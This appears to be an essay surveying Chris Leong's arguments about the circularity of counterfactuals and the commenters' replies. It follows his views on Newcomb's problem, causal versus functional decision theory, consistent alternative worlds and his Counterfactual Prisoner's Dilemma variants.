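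In a comment thread, tailcalled tried to construct a crazy account of evolution and found it surprisingly hard. If causation ran backwards, an organism's genes would assemble themselves as its body "undecays from death". Its genes at conception would then be an effect of its life, so we could no longer ask how it would have turned out with different ones. This is some evidence that evolution constrains which counterfactuals are reasonable, though tailcalled granted that in theory any observations have infinitely many causal explanations.

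### Can we compare decision theories without already having one?

A reader of tailcalled's post objected that deciding whether one decision theory outperforms another is "decision-theory complete", meaning that you can't do it without first solving decision theory. Leong had linked to a post by Caspar Oesterheld arguing that there may be no neutral performance metric for comparing causal and evidential decision theory. Leong considered this very similar to his own claim.

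The objection works against the designer argument if that argument is meant as a foundation for CDT, because the designer ranks programs by the effects of deploying them, which is how a CDT agent ranks acts. Tailcalled concluded only that if you already accept some counterfactuals about which successor to build, you are committed to many more about what the successor should do.

But this doesn't mean that every decision theory will recommend itself. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (July 2022), Leong discussed an argument by Stephen Casper, who imagines an agent outside the universe using CDT to choose the source code of an agent inside it. Casper concludes that the inner agent should use FDT. Leong read the argument as part of a search for reflective equilibrium, in which we revise our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together. We have to start from some assumptions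 and may end up rejecting them, so using CDT to argue for FDT need not be self-defeating, though it looks that way at first.

Casper and tailcalled both start with a designer who uses causal decision theory, but they reach different conclusions because in Casper's case others can predict the program's behaviour from its code. If the designer chooses the code before the predictor looks at it, the choice affects both the prediction and the act, so even a causal designer wants a program that takes one box. Leong's claim that an agent will endorse its own set of worlds was therefore too strong. This correction helps him, because circular justification that always led back to the same answer could never correct a mistake.

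The starting point still matters. Casper's designer is outside the universe, before any prediction is made. A CDT agent already in front of the boxes can't cause a different prediction by changing its code now, so it has no reason to become a one-boxer for this problem. Leong felt "unstuck" because he now had a specific circular argument to examine, but he didn't know whether this was the best way to handle circularity.

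### Do Pearl's models already solve the problem?

Zack M. Davis thought they did. An agent can observe the weather, a sprinkler and a wet pavement, learn how they are related, and use a causal model to work out what would happen if the sprinkler were off. Darmani, another LessWrong user, submitted an introduction to causal models as a prize entry and argued that they involve no circularity.

Darmani's calculation for the sprinkler shows why this is a serious reply. You write a program with random inputs that models how the weather, the sprinkler and the grass affect one another, then add a second copy with the same inputs but the sprinkler switched off. To find out whether the grass would have been wet without the sprinkler on a day when it came on, you run the program many times, keep only the runs in which the sprinkler came on in the first copy, and look at the grass in the second. In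 Darmani's example, the grass in the second copy is wet in half of all runs, but in none of the runs you kept. This would happen if, for example, the sprinkler came on exactly when it wasn't raining.

Leong replied that a method can depend on counterfactuals without mentioning them. An intervention seems to require that we could either intervene or not, though only one of these happens. He suspected that even variables might depend on counterfactuals. Without counterfactuals, we can record that a light switch is on at a certain time, but not that it could have been off. "The number of apples we would find if we counted" is also a counterfactual unless somebody counts them.

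Darmani is right that the calculation isn't circular once we have the model. But somebody has to choose the model, and Newcomb's problem shows how much depends on that choice. Darmani had the agent's type determine both the prediction and the act, which makes one-boxing the better option. Leong thought this looked like deciding in advance to take one box, when the interesting case is an agent who had no chance to do so. Darmani answered that the predicted and actual choices have to match, so a causal graph can represent them as one node. That gives the right answer, but the modeller has to put the dependence in by hand, and Yudkowsky and Soares had already said they lacked a general method for finding such dependences.

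Koen Holtman rejected Newcomb's problem as a test of decision theories, and claimed that most people on LessWrong did too but rarely posted about it. Leong replied that Holtman could still evaluate the arguments for circularity. Leong was right, since none of the six steps mentions a predictor. But Leong found Pearl's models insufficient mainly because CDT fails in Newcomb's problem, so someone who shares Holtman's view has much less reason to look beyond them.

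### Is there anything special about counterfactuals?

Gordon Seidoh Worley thought this was ordinary epistemic circularity. We need a criterion to tell which beliefs are true, but we already need some true beliefs to know whether the criterion is good. Worley held that our purposes determine where we stop asking. Leong accepted that all epistemology is circular and that probability might be circular in the same way, but he thought counterfactuals were different because they turn up everywhere and are so hard to avoid. Our understanding of chairs, for example, doesn't seem circular in quite the same way. Being so pervasive makes counterfactuals more important than chairs, but it doesn't show that their circularity needs a special solution.

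Steven Byrnes thinks the brain builds a model of the world, and that counterfactual reasoning is a type of operation on that model. If someone asks you whether a rainbow-coloured tree has green leaves, you might say no based on what you know about cartoons, where the leaves would be rainbow-coloured too, or yes based on what you know about botany. Your answer depends on which knowledge you trust more, not on the nature of counterfactuals. In the same way, "if the Earth were a flat disk, the north pole would be in the centre" is nonsense because of what we know about the Earth. Byrnes therefore doubts that we can separate good counterfactual reasoning from good reasoning in general, and expects progress on Newcomb's problem to come from discussing decision theory directly.

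Leong didn't see why the two had to be separable. If they aren't, we might learn something about reasoning in general by studying counterfactuals. He was interested in how the mental machinery works mainly as a step towards using it well. However, Byrnes's point counts against the hope that we can use a general account of counterfactuals to decide which ones to use, and Leong's circularity argument hadn't produced a rule for choosing them.

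A commenter on the 2021 essay questioned whether there is a single thing to explain. The commenter thought the sentence "if Lee Harvey Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, the US would be richer today" was vague in the way the word "chair" is vague. It helps people communicate, perhaps by conveying that Kennedy had good economic policies, but it needn't guide anyone's decisions. Learning that Kennedy had survived is a different case, because you would conclude that the history books are wrong. Mathematicians mostly suppose false things for another purpose, to derive a contradiction.

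Leong agreed with almost all of this, but thought the different kinds of counterfactuals were probably built on the same intuitions, perhaps on an inner simulator that can represent situations that aren't real. He was open to there being several simulators. Even if there is only one, the different kinds could still have different justifications. His argument from usefulness applies most directly to counterfactuals that guide decisions, and historians or mathematicians may have other reasons for using them.

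### Is the concept circular, or only its justification?

The six steps lead to the conclusion that we can't justify one way of constructing counterfactuals without using counterfactuals. In his prize announcement, Leong made the stronger claim that we can't make sense of counterfactuals without already having the concept. He raised this difference in a footnote and gave two responses.

One argument was that a machine can manipulate symbols without any concept of counterfactuals, but we can't understand what it is doing without them, because even describing it requires statements like "if given string of symbols s, do y". This is only partly convincing. Such an instruction can be a plain conditional about the inputs that actually arrive, and someone could check it against a complete record of those inputs without imagining any others. We need a counterfactual to ask what the machine would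 have done with an input it never received. That question is important for predictors, but understanding it might only require understanding the machine's program.

Leong also responded that performing well in a variety of circumstances is part of what counterfactuals are, not just a reason for using them. If we define them that way, the definition does refer to circumstances that may never arise. But tailcalled and Darmani define counterfactuals as what follows from changing part of a causal model. Leong would say that "changing" already assumes alternatives. They could reply that it just means writing down a second model, and that both models exist.

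Jessica Taylor, another researcher in the discussion, made an argument that helps Leong more. She said that two theories disagree only if they disagree in some possible world, so even choosing an experiment to decide between them involves considering results that may not occur. Leong took this as further evidence that counterfactuals are too fundamental to understand from outside. Taylor's argument does make them look indispensable, but a concept can be indispensable without being circular. The case for a circular justification is strong, at least for the counterfactuals we use in decisions. But the case for a circular concept depends on rejecting definitions like Darmani's, and Leong's objections to those are mostly about where the model comes from.

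## The 2022 view: fitting choice into a deterministic world

Leong got a new idea from a call with Stephen Casper in July 2022. Casper liked to distinguish thinking of someone as an object from thinking of them as an agent, which reminded Leong of his own distinction between the world as it is and the world with imagined alternatives added. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, Leong wrote that decision theory involves an "ontological shift", a change in one's basic picture of what exists, after which old concepts have to be mapped onto new ones.

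That August, Leong developed the idea. We ordinarily think that several choices are really open to us, and that the "best possible choice" is the one that leads to the best of several ways the world could actually go. But if the universe is deterministic, we could only have made one choice, so we have to work out what "best possible choice" means. CDT defines it using decision counterfactuals. Updateless theories define it differently, in a way Leong thought handled perfect predictors better but left too much unclear about how to construct the alternatives. He wasn't surprised that neither approach was neat, because nothing in a deterministic world plainly corresponds to the ordinary idea of choice.

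*What is a decision theory as a mathematical object* asks what kind of object a decision theory is. It could be a function that takes a state and an act and returns probabilities for the worlds that might result. But EDT only needs the state to include probabilities, while CDT needs a causal model and FDT a logical one. Leong gave the same explanation in reply, saying that we expect a single kind of object because we assume our ordinary picture of choice is consistent. If we have to repair that picture, we shouldn't be surprised to end up with several kinds. This explains the variety, but it doesn't settle which repair to prefer.

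### Does quantum mechanics help?

Leong thought that quantum mechanics only moves the determinism from the state of the world to the probabilities, which leaves no more room for free will. One commenter objected that if things could objectively have happened differently, the world isn't deterministic, whether or not anyone has free will.

The objection has some merit, because if a quantum event in an agent's brain gives it a 1% chance of turning right, then there is a possible world with the same laws and the same past in which it turns right. But in that world the agent turns right through a random lapse, and the agent wants to know what would happen if it decided to turn right. TAG, a commenter on *Decisions*, Leong's December 2022 follow-up, suggested that the problem might be easier without determinism. Leong expected it to be harder, and thought it foolish to attempt a quantum decision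 theory before having one that worked for Newtonian physics.

### Consistency against comparability

Leong had previously thought he had a conclusive case for one-boxing. Many people resist one-boxing because it seems to require the choice to cause the earlier prediction. In *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, he answered them with an example about a student and an exam. In "raw reality" there is one world, in which the student either studies and passes or goes to the beach and fails. The result is fixed partly because the student's decision is fixed. "Augmented reality" includes the alternatives we construct, so it has two worlds that the student can compare. The single result in raw reality therefore doesn't imply that studying makes no difference.

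He then applied this to Newcomb's problem. Since we construct the alternatives, they can have different pasts as well as different futures, as his raw counterfactuals do. We work backwards from the choice only while building the alternative world, and causes still come before their effects inside it.

By August 2022 this no longer seemed enough to him. He had shown that we may edit the past, but not why we should. Editing it preserves three consistency conditions:

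- **Prediction:** the agent's act matches what Omega predicted.
- **Money:** box B contains $1 million if and only if Omega predicted one-boxing.
- **Physics:** each moment follows from the one before it according to the laws of physics.

But we also want the alternatives to be comparable, and it is easier to defend a comparison between two acts if the agent faces the same situation in both. Suppose you in fact take one box, and box B is full. There are at least three ways to imagine yourself taking both:

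| What we change besides the choice | Prediction | Money | Physics | Is box B still full? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the past | Broken | Holds | Broken | Yes |
| Only the prediction and the contents of box B | Holds | Holds | Broken | No |
| The whole past, as needed | Holds | Holds | Holds | No |

If we imagine a one-boxer two-boxing but keep the past fixed, Omega's prediction is wrong and the choice doesn't follow from the state of the agent's brain a moment earlier. Changing the whole past to fit the choice removes both inconsistencies, but then we are comparing an agent who faces a full box with one who faces an empty box. A two-boxer can object that this comparison is unfair, and Leong's argument about backwards causation doesn't address that objection.

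He had once been inclined to say that the consistency conditions define Newcomb's problem, so anyone who drops them is discussing a different problem. He now saw that this leads back to social convention, which he thought could describe how people construct counterfactuals but not how they should. He hoped instead that studying how evolution produced both demands would help reconcile them.

Academic philosophers have also found a conflict between CDT and determinism. Adam Elga posed a dilemma for CDT in deterministic worlds, and Fusco defends CDT against it partly by considering laws of nature as predictors. The comparison fits Leong's list because a law and a perfect predictor both rule out the alternative that we have to imagine when we apply CDT.

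### Choosing between whole universes

In *Decisions*, Leong came down on the side of consistency. He started from three claims that can't all be true:

1. We have free will in the sense that nothing settles our choices before we make them.
2. The past and present are fixed independently of what we decide.
3. At the moment of decision, each state of the brain allows only one choice.

Leong rejected the first claim, but doing so doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because a CDT agent can also reject free will and still hold the past fixed in its imagined worlds. To get one-boxing, Leong also has to let the past vary between those worlds.

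Leong argued that in problems like Newcomb's, we clearly have to carry at least some effects of a different choice back into the past. He knew of no good rule for carrying back only some of them. Once the worlds we are comparing have different pasts, we lose the main advantage of keeping the past the same, and we need another way to tell whether the worlds are comparable. So he thought we may as well carry back all of the effects. He admitted that this wasn't conclusive, but thought that at worst it would be "a productive error".

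The result is one consistent universe for each option. Leong then imagined an agent outside all of them who picks the universe with the highest utility. In Newcomb's problem, the agent inside that universe takes one box. The same holds in the transparent version, where Leong again treated seeing the million as a fact about the actual world only.

This may seem to explain one choice by another. Leong replied that the outside agent can safely have the naive kind of free will. Omega predicts the agent inside the universe, and the outside agent's choice comes neither before nor after that prediction, so Newcomb's problem doesn't arise again. He doubted that we could remove the naive idea of free will altogether, since we need some notion of a decision even to prefer one account of decisions to another.

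Leong recognised that his picture strongly resembled timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, and hoped that spelling it out would make it easier to tell which things depend on the same calculation. He concluded that we should one-box if we accept the shift. This is more cautious than his earlier claim to have a conclusive case, and the caution is justified, because he had simply said it was clear that effects need to be carried back, and a defender of CDT will deny this. He also assumed that someone had already checked that the universes were fair to compare, the question he had raised in August.

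### How different is a consistent world?

Jessica Taylor had explored a similar approach in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020). She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A and then does X. Later it runs A and confirms that A outputs X. If it still believes it could have done Y, it seems to need a logical counterfactual in which A outputs Y. She offers two ways to avoid needing one.

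One view, counterfactual nonrealism, says there is no fact about what would have happened. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what follows from doing X or from doing Y. Once it knows what it will do, every statement about what follows from the other act is trivially true. This view makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, because they know different things, and it also allows the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem.

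The other approach is policy-dependent source code. One program can't produce two policies, so if the robot had done Y on learning its code, it would have had different code, say B, and would have seen B instead of A. This removes the contradiction, but it makes what the robot sees depend on its whole policy, not just on its earlier acts. Taylor preferred this approach.

Abram Demski objected that the nearest consistent world might be very different from ours. Suppose an agent has repeatedly learned that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To consider going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that goes right despite this experience. Perhaps such agents mostly exist in worlds where this history is very unlikely and going right usually pays $100. The agent would then go right for a reason that has nothing to do with its actual choice. Taylor replied that it is even stranger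 to imagine that a program for maximising utility outputs the worse option. Demski found this more plausible than he had at first, but thought the problem remained. Taylor later said that policy-dependent source code worked less well than she had believed.

Demski's objection also applies to Leong's argument that we may as well carry back everything. The more of the past we change, the more likely we are to change something irrelevant that affects the payoff. This danger is easy to miss in Newcomb's problem because the problem's description specifies which differences matter.

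### Which comes first, agency or counterfactuals?

Leong had already rejected a literal reading of logical counterfactuals. He found policy-dependent source code promising but thought any attempt to justify it would lead back to his circularity argument. He had also become more open to nonrealism.

Taylor and Leong disagreed about what to treat as basic. Taylor started from agency, arguing that a theory is falsifiable only if some agent is able to falsify it, and she took "able" to imply freedom. Leong thought we need only the statement "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false", without the further claim that I could have run it. Taylor thought the two versions were pretty much equivalent, but Leong replied that a determinist can accept his while denying that anyone could have run the experiment.

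Leong also wanted to say that an AI models its situation as though it had free will, rather than that it believes it does, just as he might round every number in a calculation to simplify it without believing they are all whole numbers. Taylor replied to the August post that without real choices there is no obvious reason to have a theory of decisions. You could score the acts, but there would be no sense in which you "can" choose the highest-scoring one. Leong answered that counterfactuals are useful stories grounded in evolved instincts, and asked why the choices had to be real as well.

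Leong's version assumes less. A program that scores acts and performs the best one will do so whether or not it has free will. But Taylor's question is hard to answer for Leong's outside agent, which picks a universe freely. If that agent is fictional, Leong still has to explain why its choice should guide ours.

### Leaving details blank

Another commenter suggested that an agent can use a partial model, which specifies only some facts, instead of complete alternative worlds. The agent fills in the other facts as it reasons, in an order called "logical time", which need not match physical time. When it decides, it fills in its choice everywhere at once, including in any prediction of that choice.

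This could ease the conflict between consistency and comparability. In Newcomb's problem, the agent starts with one model in which the choice, the prediction and the contents of box B are all blank. One-boxing and two-boxing are two ways to complete it, and they are comparable because they share this starting model, even though they don't share a past. Deciding what to leave blank is difficult, in much the same way as deciding what to erase. The commenter thought our values would have to guide how we fill in the details, and that this moved towards Leong's social convention, but in a form that could tell us what to do.

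A different objection was that determinism never removed the alternatives. Agents have limited knowledge, so they can always assign probabilities to several possibilities. This explains why a deterministic agent can deliberate, but it doesn't resolve Newcomb's problem. An agent that doesn't know whether it will one-box still has to decide whether to treat the contents of box B as varying with its choice.

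### From acts to policies

In the discussion of his prize, Leong told Taylor that he had become more enthusiastic about evaluating policies instead of single acts, mainly because of his Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. He published it in December 2019, and LessWrong credits it to him and the user Cousin_it, who thought of it independently.

In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying gets you nothing in the actual world. In Leong's symmetrical variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if she predicts that you would have paid had it landed the other way.

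| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Whether you see heads or tails, refusing leaves you $100 better off if you treat your response to the other outcome as fixed. But an agent that refuses in both cases gets $0, while one that pays in both gets $9,900 however the coin lands. Leong concluded that it is a mistake to consider only the branch you are in.

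A commenter replied that you don't need to evaluate policies to get this answer. If you know you would make the same choice on heads and tails, paying now is good evidence that Omega predicted you would pay, so you can expect the $10,000 in the actual world. You could therefore pay here and refuse in counterfactual mugging. Leong accepted that this works for an agent that knows its two choices will match, though he thought there might be a way to amend the problem. His concession weakens the case for policies considerably, because the symmetry that makes the example persuasive also makes it reasonable to expect the choices to match.

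Leong's most recent post on the subject, *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, appeared no later than 1 May 2026. Ihor Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom* prompted it. Kendiukhov argues that rational agents can drop one of the standard assumptions behind expected utility, and quotes Scott Garrabrant's complaint that arguments for utility assume you stop caring about worlds where an observation went differently. In Leong's new version, Omega flips a coin, predicts what you would do if it had landed the other way, and seals her prediction in an envelope. She then tells you the result and asks for $1. If she predicted that you would have refused, she does $1 million of damage to you. Whichever way the coin lands, you lose $1 if you always pay and $1 million if you never pay.

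One reader said he would refuse, because the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. But an agent that reasons this way however the coin lands will find a refusal written in the envelope, which does exist. Another reader pointed out that the original version involves a bribe while the new one involves a threat, and that it may be wise to reject threats to avoid encouraging them. Leong responded by stipulating that nobody would ever know and that Omega would never do it again.

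A third asked why any of this should persuade defenders of CDT, who already know that they lose to predictors like Omega. In the post, Leong says only that it would be surprising if a theory failed against perfect predictors "without having deeper issues". Someone who thinks that Omega simply punishes rational agents in Newcomb's problem can say the same here, despite the larger penalty.
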